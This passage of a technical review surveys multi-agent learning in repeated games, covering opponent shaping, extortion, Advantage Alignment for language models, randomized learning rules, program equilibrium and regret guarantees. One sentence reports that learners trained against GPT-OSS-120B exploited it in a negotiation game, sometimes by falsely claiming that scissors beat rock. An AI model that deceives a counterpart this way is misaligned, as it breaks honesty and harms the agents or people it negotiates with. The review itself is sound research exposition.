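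Suppose a fixed strategy depends only on its co-player's last move, with one random probability of cooperating after cooperation and another after defection. With the payoffs that Weis and colleagues used, cooperating with it is the better choice only if the first probability is at least 50 percentage points higher than the second. About one random strategy in eight meets this condition, though the exact share in the pool differs because those strategies could also depend on their own last move. An agent therefore does best to test each co-player, defect against most of them, and cooperate with the few that reciprocate. Learning to do this makes the agent's later behaviour depend on how the co-player treats it.

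Weis and colleagues checked the rest of the explanation in stages:

1. They trained an agent only against fixed strategies. Within a single game, it identified the strategy it faced and moved to the best reply.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, using the frozen agent's tendency to adapt. The extortioner earned about 0.9 per round with PPI and 1.25 with A2C, where mutual cooperation gives 1.
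3. They trained two extortioners against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more within the game, and the changes to their parameters then reinforced this.

With PPI, the third stage ended in cooperation. With A2C, the agents moved towards cooperation at first, but in some runs they later fell back to defection, which Weis and colleagues attribute to unstable training. Meulemans and colleagues had found the same sequence with naive learners, except that those learners updated between games instead of adapting during a game.

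### Why labels led to defection

When Weis and colleagues labelled the co-players, the agents ended up in mutual defection. They labelled fixed strategies with their cooperation probabilities and other learners with a row of zeros, which gave no information about a learner's policy or learning rule.

The agents also defected when the researchers removed the fixed strategies, so that the learning agents played only each other. With PPI, this also changed the pretraining data, but A2C agents, which had no pretraining, defected too.

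The two failures probably have a common cause. With labels, an agent can look up the best reply to a fixed strategy, so it doesn't need to test the strategy. The row of zeros also lets the agent treat games against other learners as a separate problem. In those games, it is in much the same position as an agent that has only met other learners, and it has no reason to respond to good treatment. If neither agent responds, defection is the best reply for both.

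A version that revealed only each co-player's type would test whether agents keep adapting to learners when they still have to work out the fixed strategies themselves. Neither version would reveal how a co-player learns. The result is therefore evidence against revealing identity and policy during this kind of training, and is only indirectly relevant to publishing a learning rule.

### Language models that use each other's rewards in training

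Piche and colleagues began by training several families of language models with ordinary reinforcement learning in the IPD and two negotiation games. The models often started out fairly cooperative, but training made them greedy in all three games. The researchers then adapted a shaping method called Advantage Alignment. It needs each action's advantage, which measures how much better the return was after that action than in comparable games. In ordinary training, an agent makes an action more likely in proportion to its own advantage, A₁. Advantage Alignment replaces this by

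A₁(t) + βγ · A₂(t) · Σ γ^(t−k) · A₁(k), summed over the earlier rounds k

Here A₂ is the co-player's advantage, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the added term. The sum is positive if the agent has recently done well and negative if it has done badly.

For example, the IPD experiments use β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. An action that helps the co-player but hurts the agent might have A₂ = 1 and A₁ = −0.5. If the sum over earlier rounds is 2, the total is −0.5 + 0.9 = 0.4, and the agent becomes more likely to help. If the sum is −2, the total is −1.4, and the agent becomes less likely to help. The agent therefore learns to reward a co-player after good rounds and punish it after bad ones.

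With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, models trained in this way averaged 2.96 per round against each other. When Piche and colleagues set β to zero, the average was 1.0, the payoff when both always defect. Playing half of the training games against earlier versions of the same agent did not help without the added term.

The formula requires the co-player's advantages, and therefore its rewards, but only during training. After training, the model receives only its own observations and its parameters stay fixed, so it has no learning rule to hide. It responds to its co-player through its policy, which resembles tit-for-tat in the iterated prisoner's dilemma.

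In a more demanding game called Trust-and-Split, two agents divide ten coins in each round. Each has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The coins are worth 10 each to the agent with the winning hand and 1 each to the other, and the agents exchange messages before proposing a split. The average scores per round were:

| Training method | Against itself | Against greedy agents |
|---|---|---|
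| Ordinary, own reward only | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Ordinary, sum of both rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 |

Agents trained on the sum of both rewards cooperated almost perfectly with each other, but greedy agents took advantage of them. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment missed some of the gains from cooperation but avoided most of the losses to greedy agents.

Piche and colleagues then froze these agents and trained new learners against them with ordinary reinforcement learning. The learners learned to cooperate, because cooperation was the best reply to a policy that punished greed. Learners trained against GPT-OSS-120B, a larger OpenAI model, instead learned to exploit it, sometimes by falsely stating that scissors beat rock. Both groups could practise against a frozen model throughout training, so access to the model did not determine whether exploitation worked.

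The method sometimes fails. Two of eight training runs in each negotiation game ended in greedy play, and one run in the IPD was unstable. All the successful runs used a single model, Qwen-2.5-7B, and three attempts with a model from another family broke down. Lee and colleagues also tried to rebuild the original, small-network version of Advantage Alignment for the IPD and failed in all six runs.

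### A visible rule and visible responsiveness

The cooperating agents in these experiments had little information about each other's learning, but each could observe that the other responded to its behaviour. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, measure this responsiveness by r, the difference between an agent's probabilities of cooperating after cooperation and after defection. As in the earlier donation game, cooperating more raises an agent's payoff only if its co-player's r is above c/b. This condition does not include the co-player's learning rule. A tit-for-tat player therefore gives its co-player a strong reason to cooperate even if it publishes nothing, while an agent that always defects and never learns gives no such reason even if it truthfully publishes that rule.

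Responsiveness can be harder to detect when it is weak or noisy. Suppose that b = 2 and c = 1, so the threshold is 0.5. A co-player that cooperates 80 percent of the time after cooperation and 20 percent after defection has an r of 0.6. An observer would need to see about 130 responses to each kind of move, or about 260 rounds, to be reasonably confident that r is above the threshold, whereas it could recognize tit-for-tat after a handful of rounds.

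A visible rule can give an agent a reason to reciprocate before its co-player is responsive enough. In the LOLA calculation, while r was below c/b, only the expected effect on the co-player's learning favoured reciprocity. Agents that cannot see or guess the rule need something else to help them reach that threshold. DUOS had shared payoffs between copies, the agents of Weis and colleagues had a pool of fixed strategies, and those of Piche and colleagues had access to each other's advantages during training. Hiding the rule after training did not remove any of these aids.

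Wolfe and Plotkin describe another way past the threshold that requires no foresight. They simulated 2,500 naive gradient learners. Each started with a random strategy and adjusted it to improve its average payoff against the whole population. When all had the same learning rate, they ended up always defecting. When their rates varied widely, the population approached generous tit-for-tat, which always returns cooperation and sometimes forgives defection. Slow learners kept their initial reciprocity long enough for others to benefit from cooperating with them. No agent used information about another's learning rate, but each agent's gradient depended on the others' current strategies.

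### When transparency helps and when it hurts

Some research does find that agents cooperate more when they know more about each other. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) studied programs that receive information about each other before playing a prisoner's dilemma. With full transparency, a program can be written to cooperate only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Two such programs cooperate with each other, and neither can be exploited. The researchers then limited what the programs could learn about each other, and found that more transparency increased both how much cooperation was stable and how much emerged as successful programs became more common.

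In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had language models play a single-round prisoner's dilemma after telling them how similar their co-player was to them, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. Six of the nine models always defected at 0 percent and always cooperated at 100 percent. Of the other three, GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection throughout, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 percent and stopped cooperating at higher scores. Cooperation hardly depended on how the researchers had calculated the score, and some models responded even to random numbers, so a similarity score can raise cooperation without giving an agent any true information about its co-player.

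These results are compatible with those of Weis and colleagues. In a game played once, an agent has no earlier behaviour to respond to, so it can make its move depend on the other agent only by using advance information about it. In a repeated game, it can respond to what the other agent does, and advance information may replace that response.

Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, found a similar effect in a population of 32 Q-learners that chose their partners for a prisoner's dilemma. When agents saw only a partner's last action, revealing which individual they faced reduced mutual cooperation to below 30 percent of interactions. When they saw the last five or ten actions, cooperation stayed above 50 percent and the effect of identity was no longer statistically significant. Son and colleagues suggest that identity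 made exploitation easier to learn, because a defector only had to learn to defect against its chosen partner, while a cooperator chosen by many agents had to learn separately to retaliate against each defector among them.

Labels can also reduce cooperation when agents have nothing to gain from exploiting each other. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, gave groups of language models tasks with a shared goal, such as electing a leader. Showing each agent's model family reduced the success rate from 96 to 81 percent, as agents grouped with others that shared their label. They did the same when the researchers shuffled the labels or replaced them with colours. The tasks gave agents no incentive to defect, so the results are evidence about how language models react to labels, not about reciprocity.

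### The comparison that is still missing

None of these studies, and no other known experiment, disclosed a learning rule to some agents and withheld it from otherwise identical ones. The closest experiment, in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020), varied the learning rate that two LOLA agents assumed for each other in a prisoner's dilemma while keeping their true rate at 1. It used 100 runs for each of seven assumed rates, from 0.1 to 100. Mutual cooperation became more likely as the assumed rate rose to about 3, where it was almost certain, and less likely at higher rates, although it remained the most common outcome.

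The agents therefore cooperated most when they assumed a learning rate about three times the true one. If disclosure had led these agents to use the correct rate, they would have cooperated less often than agents that overestimated it threefold, but more often than agents that greatly underestimated it. The experiment does not measure the effect of disclosure, because LOLA agents use whatever rate the researcher gives them and cannot correct it from experience.

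DUOS would be convenient for a direct test. Researchers could give its update network a description of the co-player's rule in half of the training runs and a blank in the other half, keeping everything else the same. They would also have to credit each copy with only its own payoff, because shared credit rewards copies for cooperating whether or not they can see the rule.

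## What happens if the learning rule is randomized?

Even an agent with a published learning rule is hard to predict if its updates are random. A designer can randomize them in three main ways:

- With added noise, the agent works out its usual step and then adds a random amount, drawn afresh each time, that averages zero.
- With a redrawn rate, the agent moves in its usual direction but draws a new learning rate before every step.
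- With a secret draw, the agent picks a learning rate (or a whole rule) at random once, keeps it, and tells nobody.

Randomizing a learner's updates makes each one harder to predict, but a shaper that maximizes its average return only needs to predict the average update. For one-step shaping of the kind LOLA does, randomization therefore changes the incentive to shape only if it also changes how strongly the learner responds on average.

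### Only the average rate counts

The derivation below is this reference's own, and no known experiment has tested it. It starts from LOLA's look-ahead, where agent 1's return after the co-player's next step is approximately

V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∂V₁/∂θ₂

Suppose the co-player draws a rate H before each step and also adds noise ε:

Δθ₂ = H · ∂V₂/∂θ₂ + ε

The rate has mean η̄, the noise has mean zero, and neither depends on what agent 1 does. Averaging over both gives

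V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + η̄ · ∂V₂/∂θ₂ · ∂V₁/∂θ₂

The noise has dropped out, and only the mean of the random rate remains. Agent 1 therefore has the same expected gradient as it would against a co-player that always learns at rate η̄ with no noise. Its shaping term is

η̄ · ∂V₁/∂θ₂ · ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂

The same formula applies, at least at first, when the co-player's rate is drawn in secret and then stays fixed. Agent 1 doesn't know the rate, so η̄ is the average rate under agent 1's beliefs.

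In the earlier donation game, player 1's gradient on its own reciprocity was −0.104 + 8.86η, which is positive when η is above about 0.012. Here is what happens to it under several ways of setting player 2's rate:

| Player 2's learning rate | Average | Player 1's expected gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.02 | 0.02 | +0.073 |
| 0.002 or 0.038, equally likely | 0.02 | +0.073 |
| 0.2 one time in ten, otherwise 0 | 0.02 | +0.073 |
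| Anywhere between 0 and 0.02, equally likely | 0.01 | −0.016 |
| 0.02 or −0.02, equally likely | 0 | −0.104 |

In the third row, player 2 usually doesn't learn at all, yet player 1 has just as much reason to reciprocate as in the first row. In the fourth row, player 1 becomes less reciprocal, but randomness isn't the cause, because player 1 would do the same against a fixed rate of 0.01.

In the last row, the shaping incentive disappears completely, but only because player 2 moves against its own interest half of the time and so learns nothing on average. Nobody can steer such a player or make it more cooperative by treating it well. Player 1 therefore follows only its naive gradient and reciprocates less. A LOLA agent's reasons to exploit a learner and to reciprocate both come from the shaping term, so noise that removes one also removes the other.

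Once r₂ is above c/b (one third here), player 1 has an incentive to reciprocate even without shaping, so player 2 can randomize its learning without removing that incentive.

### Where averages are not enough

The result is exact in the table because player 1's return is linear in q₂, the only thing player 2 learns there. Where the return curves, the spread of the steps matters as well as their average. For example, if noise moves player 2's reciprocity up or down by 0.05 with equal chance, player 1's naive gradient changes from −0.104 to −0.102. The curvature slightly favours reciprocity in this game, but it could have the opposite effect in another.

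Larger rates make the curvature more important. For the tandem bicycle, *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* gives the total effort at which two LOLA riders settle, if each assumes that the other learns at rate η:

x + y = (1 − 2η + 4η²) / (1 − 2η)²

Total effort is 1 at a rate of 0, about 1.31 at 0.1 and about 2.11 at 0.2. (The formula uses LOLA's exact look-ahead, while the 4/3 given earlier for a rate of 0.1 came from the straight-line approximation.) If half of all pairs assumed a rate of 0 and the other half assumed 0.2, total effort would average 1.56. If every pair instead assumed that each step's rate was 0 or 0.2 with equal chance, their expected gradients would be zero at a total effort of about 1.29, close to the 1.31 for a fixed rate of 0.1. A rate that the riders cannot foresee therefore acts much like its average, even in this game. Telling them the rate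 in advance has a larger effect, and here it makes the average outcome worse.

Noise that is neutral in a single step can also change where learning ends up after many updates. Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games*, studied follow-the-regularized-leader, a family of no-regret methods that includes Multiplicative Weights, under persistent random shocks to players' payoff observations and strategy updates. In any game and at any noise level, every player at some point comes arbitrarily close to playing a single action all the time. This is plausibly because these methods add up past scores, so the shocks add up too until one action is far ahead. *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments* (2025) found that unbiased noise in payoffs can let cooperators and defectors coexist stably in a prisoner's dilemma, which cannot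 happen in that model without noise.

A shaper may also have trouble estimating the average learning rate. LOLA already relies on second derivatives that are hard to estimate from samples, as Garcia Segura and colleagues point out, and a random co-player makes its data even noisier. Suppose player 1 could observe each of player 2's steps exactly and needed reasonable confidence that the average rate was above 0.012. It would have to see about 20 updates if the rate was 0.002 or 0.038, but about 210 if the rate was 0.2 one time in ten and otherwise 0. Until then, a cautious player 1 might treat player 2 as unresponsive. A designer who randomizes with rare, large updates may therefore lose cooperation even though the average rate hasn't changed.

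If player 1 is risk-averse, it will want player 2's random rate to matter less. The rate matters most when player 2's payoff slope is steep, because player 2 then moves furthest. In the example, the slope starts out negative and player 1 can flatten it by reciprocating more, so risk aversion at first gives it another reason to reciprocate. Once r₁ passes one third, the slope is positive and more reciprocity makes it steeper, so risk aversion then discourages reciprocity.

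### One draw or many

Player 1 can discover a secretly drawn learning rate more quickly when the possible rates are farther apart. Suppose player 2 has drawn either 0.002 or 0.038. After ten updates against an unchanged player 1, its baseline cooperation falls from 0.20 to 0.19 at the slow rate and to 0.04 at the fast one. A few dozen rounds would usually be enough to tell the two apart. If player 2 is slow, player 1's expected gradient then drops from 0.073 to −0.086, and player 1 stops reciprocating. If player 2 is fast, the gradient rises to 0.233, and player 1 tries harder to shape player 2.

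If the learning rate is redrawn at each update, the randomness averages out over time. If each draw is either 0.002 or 0.038, with a mean of 0.02, every rate differs from the mean by 90 percent, but the sum of a hundred independent draws typically differs from its mean by only 9 percent. An exploiter that plans a hundred updates ahead can therefore predict fairly well how far the learner will have moved, which an exploiter that commits to a fixed strategy doesn't need to do.

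A learner that randomizes can do worse if it hides the result of the draw. In strategic classification, people change their visible features to get a favourable decision from a learned classifier, as loan applicants might. The learner can randomize by drawing its classifier from a set. According to *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026), earlier work found that the learner does strictly better if it reveals the draw before people respond. If it hides the draw, its total regret may grow in proportion to the number of rounds, whereas revealing it allows the regret per round to shrink towards zero. The people in that setting can't reciprocate cooperation, so the result doesn't carry over directly to the prisoner's dilemma.

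### Noise that weakens the response

The derivation kept the learner's average response fixed. Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, studied a kind of noise that weakens it, and asked how much of this noise would evolve. Their players use a learning rule called introspection dynamics. Two players meet in the same game over and over, and at each step one of them, picked at random, reconsiders its action. It compares its current payoff π with the payoff π′ that the other action would have earned against the co-player's present action, and switches with probability

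φ = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(π′ − π)))

β measures how sensitive the player is to payoffs. At β = 0, the player switches with probability 0.5 whatever the payoffs are. At a very high β, the player switches whenever the other action is better and stays whenever the other action is worse. If the other action would earn 0.5 more, the player switches with probability 0.73 at β = 2 and 0.92 at β = 5.

Randomizing β itself makes a player less responsive than a constant β with the same average, because the switching probability levels off as β rises. If the other action is 0.5 better, a player that draws β = 2 or β = 16 with equal probability switches 87 percent of the time, whereas a player with a constant β of 9 switches 99 percent of the time. To preserve responsiveness, a designer would have to hold the average switching probability constant rather than the average β.

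Couto and colleagues set the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection at R = 1 and P = 0. They proved that when both players have the same sensitivity, the long-run frequencies of the outcomes are in the proportions

- both cooperate: e^(β(R − T))
- only the first player cooperates: 1
- only the second player cooperates: 1
- both defect: e^(β(P − S))

In a prisoner's dilemma R − T is negative and P − S is positive, so a higher β means more mutual defection. Applied to the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, the model gives these average payoffs:

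| First player's β | Second player's β | First player's payoff | Second player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.23 | −0.11 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Choosing how precisely to learn is itself a prisoner's dilemma, because each player does better with the higher sensitivity whatever the other has, but both do worse when both have the higher sensitivity than when both have the lower one.

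The researchers simulated evolution in populations of 10,000 or 20,000 players that all started with β = 0. Players met at random, those with higher average payoffs reproduced more, and offspring inherited their parent's β with occasional small changes. In most prisoner's dilemmas, β rose without limit, defection spread and average payoffs fell. The exceptions were games where defecting against a cooperator gains very little. In these games, a player who cooperates occasionally makes its co-player somewhat more likely to cooperate. This benefit can outweigh the small loss from not defecting, so β settles at a finite value.

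The results across games were:

| Game | What happens to sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Most prisoner's dilemmas | Rises without limit |
| Prisoner's dilemmas with little temptation to defect | Can settle at a finite value |
| Many snowdrift games | Settles at a finite value |
| Some stag hunts where defection is the safer choice | The population splits into noisy and precise learners |
| Stag hunts where cooperation is the safer choice | Rises without limit, and cooperation rises with it |

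(The safer choice is the one that does better against a co-player that picks its action by tossing a coin.)

### How a noisy learner gets others to do the work

In the snowdrift game, a player does better to cooperate if the other defects, and to defect if the other cooperates. An article from the Max Planck Society, *When noisy decision-making becomes a strategic advantage*, compares the game to a shared office kitchen. Everyone wants it clean but would prefer that someone else cleaned it, and everyone loses if nobody does.

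In Couto and colleagues' example, a player gets 1.5 for defecting against a cooperator, 1 for mutual cooperation, 0.1 for cooperating against a defector and 0 for mutual defection. The two equilibria are the outcomes where exactly one player cooperates. Two players with β = 2 are in one of these equilibria in 63 percent of rounds, compared with 91 percent for two players with β = 16.

If one player has β = 2 and the other β = 16, the noisy player earns more. It gets there as follows:

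1. Suppose the noisy player is the one doing the cleaning. It earns 0.1 and would earn 0 if it stopped. The difference is so small that it stops with probability 0.45 when it reconsiders.
2. Now neither player is cleaning. The sensitive player starts to clean with probability 0.83 when it reconsiders, and the noisy player with probability only 0.55. The sensitive player is therefore more likely to take over.
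3. The noisy player now earns 1.5 and would get 1 if it joined in. This difference is large enough for even a noisy learner to notice, so it joins in with probability only 0.27.

The average payoffs that follow from the model put the advantage in proportion:

| First player's β | Second player's β | First player's payoff | Second player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
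| 16 | 16 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Against a sensitive co-player, a player gains less than 0.01 by being noisy instead of sensitive, while the co-player loses about 0.10. Most of the co-player's loss doesn't go to the noisy player, because the two now spend more time in outcomes where both or neither clean. Against a noisy co-player, a player does better by being sensitive. Evolution stops between these extremes, at a β of 5.58, where neither a slightly noisier nor a slightly more precise learner can spread.

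This advantage does not depend on secrecy. Players in the model never predict each other's learning, and the sensitive player takes over the cleaning in response to the noisy player's actions. Publishing β would change the outcome only if the co-player used it to hold out longer before cleaning.

Noise can benefit both sides in a stag hunt. If mutual defection is the safer equilibrium, two precise learners spend most of their time there. A noisy learner sometimes cooperates by chance, which gives a precise co-player a reason to cooperate too. In one such game, the population first evolved to a β of 3.01 and then split into two groups. One became noisier until its members chose almost at random, while the other became more precise and gave its best reply to each co-player. Couto and colleagues found that this split benefited both individuals and the population as a whole.

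These patterns do not depend entirely on introspection dynamics. The researchers also tried four other learning rules, including two forms of reinforcement learning. The details differed a lot between rules, but for each one they found games where a finite sensitivity evolved, usually games with more than one equilibrium. Three-player public goods games also produced all three patterns: unlimited growth, a finite value and a split.

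### What changes when the game repeats

In all these games, players choose between cooperating and defecting in a single round, so they cannot reciprocate. Couto and colleagues also sketched an extension in which players choose between always-defect and tit-for-tat for a whole repeated prisoner's dilemma. With this choice alone, sensitivity can grow without limit, settle at a finite value or split, depending on how much players value the future.

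The donation game with b = 2 and c = 1 shows why. If each round counts γ times as much as the one before, the average payoff per round is 1 for two tit-for-tat players and 0 for two defectors. When a defector meets a tit-for-tat player, it exploits them only in the first round, so the defector averages 2(1 − γ) and the tit-for-tat player averages −(1 − γ). The choice between the two strategies is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when γ is below one half. Above one half it is a stag hunt, where always-defect is the safer choice until γ reaches two thirds and tit-for-tat is safer beyond that.

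At the γ of 0.96 that Foerster and colleagues used, the model's formula gives the following:

| Both players' β | Share of time both use tit-for-tat |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 5 | 97% |

When a reciprocal strategy is available and the future matters enough, noise that weakens players' response to payoffs reduces cooperation, the opposite of its effect in the single-round dilemma. The calculation gives players only two strategies, one of which is tit-for-tat, so they don't have to learn to reciprocate from a random start, which naive gradient learners usually fail to do.

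## Can an agent reveal enough to cooperate without becoming exploitable?

A designer who conceals or randomizes a learning rule also withholds information that could have helped co-players cooperate. The designer could instead publish that information and choose an agent that is safe from exploitation even when others know how it works. Researchers have studied this approach at several levels of openness, up to programs that read each other's complete source code.

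### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) considers players who submit programs to a shared computer instead of choosing actions themselves. Each program can read the text of the others before it picks an action. For a prisoner's dilemma played once, Tennenholtz proposed a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects.

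If both players submit this program, both cooperate and earn R. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched earns at most P. Neither can gain by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though there are no later rounds for reward or punishment.

Agents that read each other's code can still reach an unfair outcome. Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can support any payoffs the players' strategies can produce, as long as each player gets at least what it could earn if the others punished it. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the programs could have one player always cooperate and the other cooperate only 60 percent of the time. The first player would average 1.8 and the second 3.8. The first would have no reason to submit a different program, because the second player's program would then defect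 and leave it with at most 1.

The identity check is also fragile, since adding a comment to one copy turns mutual cooperation into mutual defection. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) removed the need for identical code by using programs that reason about each other with mathematical proofs. But if the opponent is a large neural network, proving anything about its output may be difficult or impossible, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*.

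Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that needs no proofs, called ε-grounded FairBot. With a small probability ε, it cooperates unconditionally. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program to see how that program would act against FairBot, and does the same. With ε at 0.1, a meeting between two copies, A and B, might go like this:

1. A draws a random number. It has a 10 percent chance of cooperating at once, but this time it doesn't, so it runs B's program.
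2. The simulated B draws its own random number and also has to look further, so it runs A's program.
3. This simulated A draws a number in the lucky 10 percent and cooperates.
4. The simulated B copies that and cooperates, so the real A cooperates too.

The real B runs a separate chain of simulations and also cooperates, because a chain between two copies can end only when one of them cooperates unconditionally. Each chain involves an average of 1/ε programs, which is ten here. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* mentions long run times as a drawback, and they would matter if every step required running a large model.

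Oesterheld notes that FairBot resembles tit-for-tat. The earlier condition for cooperation also applies to FairBot. Its responsiveness, the rise in its probability of cooperating when the opponent cooperates instead of defecting, is 1 − ε. In a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, cooperating with it is the best reply whenever ε is below one half. At ε = 0.1, defecting against it earns 0.2 on average, while cooperating earns 1.

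FairBot has to run its opponent's program but doesn't have to understand it. Simulation gives the same treatment to two programs that act the same, which Cooper and colleagues count as an advantage. A shaper could practise on a runnable copy, but FairBot never learns, so the shaper would have no learning to steer.

### What transparent learners learn

Oesterheld designed FairBot by hand. In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, Adrian Hutter asked whether learning agents would learn something similar. Two agents repeatedly played a one-round game and updated their parameters after each round. Before acting, an agent could predict how the other would act against it and respond to that prediction. To stop the agents from predicting each other forever, each had to act without a prediction at least one time in a thousand. A policy consisted of four probabilities: the probability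 of using a prediction, and the probabilities of cooperating without one, after predicting cooperation, and after predicting defection.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent got 30 if both cooperated and 10 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 40 and the other got 0. Naive learners always ended in mutual defection, although FairBot-like policies were available to them. After 1,000 updates, pairs of LOLA agents that assumed the correct learning rate earned about 29.2 and 28.7. These agents had learned to cooperate when the other agent was predicted to cooperate. The higher earner often defected when it acted without a prediction, and its partner was more forgiving.

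Hutter also started agents close to FairBot to see whether they would stay there. Cooperation between naive learners began to decline after a few hundred updates, while LOLA agents kept cooperating for all 1,000. Against a near-copy of FairBot, an agent does slightly better by cooperating unconditionally, because this avoids occasional retaliation. A naive learner therefore learns to rely less and less on its predictions, which gives its co-player less reason to cooperate. LOLA's shaping term counteracts this drift. Transparency made cooperation possible in a one-round game, but the agents needed to account for each other's learning to reach and maintain it.

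The same transparency did much less good in chicken, where going straight against a driver who swerves earned 40, both swerving earned 30 each, swerving alone earned 0, and both going straight cost each driver 30. These are the average final payoffs for LOLA agents whose true learning rate was always 1:

| Learning rates the two agents assumed for each other | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
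| 1 and 1 | 28.8 each | 22.5 each |
| 3 and 1 | 29.4 and 29.6 | 33.0 and 9.8 |
| 3 and 3 | 29.8 each | 21.2 each |
| 3 and 10 | 29.1 and 28.7 | 39.4 and 1.0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, neither agent gained much by assuming a different rate from its co-player. In chicken, an agent that assumed a rate of 3 pushed others into swerving. When both agents assumed 3, they did little better than two naive learners, which average 20 because one always swerves and the other never does.

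Chicken could also end in the worst possible outcome, with both agents going straight. LOLA agents learned to do this when they used Foerster and colleagues' linear approximation and a high assumed learning rate. Each predicted that its own refusal to give way would make the other give way. SOS agents made the same mistake, although Letcher and colleagues had designed SOS to prevent this kind of arrogance.

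### Choosing a learning rule can itself be a prisoner's dilemma

Hutter paired a LOLA agent with an SOS agent in the tandem game and found that the LOLA agent exploits the SOS agent. Deploying LOLA is therefore the better choice whatever the other side deploys, but two LOLA agents do worse than two SOS agents. Without some coordination, Hutter expects competing deployers to choose LOLA.

Tennenholtz's construction suggests how agents could cooperate without becoming exploitable if each side can see the other's learning rule. A deployer could submit an agent that uses SOS if its co-player does and LOLA otherwise. If both sides did this, one that switched to LOLA would face a LOLA opponent and do worse. Concealment rules this out because each agent must know the other's rule before learning starts.

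### Rules that are safe to publish

Some learning rules come with a guarantee against exploitation. This is a stronger assurance than training against exploiters, as Lee and colleagues did with DUOS, because an exploiter outside the training set might still succeed. The guarantee that matters against a patient optimizer is no swap regret.

Ordinary regret compares a learner's total with what one fixed action would have earned. Swap regret asks whether the learner could have gained by replacing each of its actions with another wherever it occurred:

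swap regret = the maximum over π of Σ [u(π(aₜ), t) − u(aₜ, t)]

Here aₜ is the action the learner took in round t, u(a, t) is what action a would have earned in that round, and π maps each action to a replacement. A no-swap-regret learner's swap regret per round shrinks to zero as the game gets longer.

In the earlier game with the actions Left, Mid and Right, the mean-based learner had zero regret but a swap regret of 450, because it would have scored 450 more by playing Mid every time it played Right.

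Deng and colleagues prove that an optimizer can get no more than about its Stackelberg value, V, from a no-swap-regret learner. The proof groups the rounds by the learner's action. In the rounds where the learner played Right, the optimizer played some mix of actions. If Right was not a best reply to that mix, the learner would have gained by swapping it for a better action, so such rounds can make up only a negligible share of the game. If Right was a best reply, the optimizer averaged at most V, because V is the most it can earn when the learner best-responds. The same holds for the learner's other actions, and therefore for the whole game.

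A learner with only two actions needs no special algorithm. It can replace the first action with the second, replace the second with the first, or exchange both. The regret from exchanging both is the sum of the regrets from the two replacements, so it is small whenever ordinary regret is small.

### What this safety costs

In the prisoner's dilemma, a no-regret learner gives up almost all cooperation. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each act of cooperation adds at least 1 to its regret. Hartline gives a bound for a well-tuned version of Multiplicative Weights, whose expected regret per round is at most

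2h · √(ln k / n)

where h is the largest payoff, k the number of actions and n the number of rounds. With h = 5 and k = 2, the bound is 0.083 after 10,000 rounds, so the learner cooperates in at most about 8 percent of them. After a million rounds, it is below 1 percent.

This measure of regret leaves out the co-player's reactions. A learner that always defects against a tit-for-tat player has no regret, although it earns about 1 per round and could have earned 3 by cooperating from the start.

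If regret is measured over whole policies, including how the co-player reacts to them, this learner's regret is about 2 per round. A learner that kept this kind of regret low would have to cooperate with tit-for-tat. But a co-player that commits to extortion could exploit such a learner, because full cooperation is the best policy against Press and Dyson's factor-3 extortioner.

Low policy regret can also be impossible to achieve. Some co-players cooperate until the learner first defects and then defect forever, while others cooperate whatever happens. The learner cannot tell them apart without defecting once, and if its co-player is the first kind, that defection ends cooperation for the rest of the game.

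### Learning rules in equilibrium

*Efficient learning equilibrium* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2004) treats the choice of a learning rule as a move in a game between designers. Two rules are in learning equilibrium if neither designer can gain by switching to another rule, whatever payoffs the game turns out to have. If one designer publishes such a rule, the other still can't gain by switching, because the definition already rules out a gain from any alternative.

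For the equilibrium to be efficient, the agents must also quickly get close to the payoffs of a Nash equilibrium, and any deviation must quickly stop benefiting the agent that makes it. "Quickly" means within a number of rounds that grows at most polynomially with the number of actions and the required accuracy.

The agents begin without knowing the payoffs. In a game with two actions, cooperate (C) and defect (D), one agent plays C, C, D, D while the other plays C, D, C, D. After four rounds, they have seen all four outcomes and what each player earns in them. They then compute and play a Nash equilibrium. The schedule fixes every action during exploration, so an agent immediately notices if its co-player departs from it. The agent then punishes the co-player by holding the co-player's payoff down to what it could have secured anyway.

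In the prisoner's dilemma, the Nash equilibrium of a single round is mutual defection, so these agents would learn the game and then defect. Brafman and Tennenholtz also proved that a version exists that aims for the highest total payoff. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, that means mutual cooperation, with defection as the punishment.

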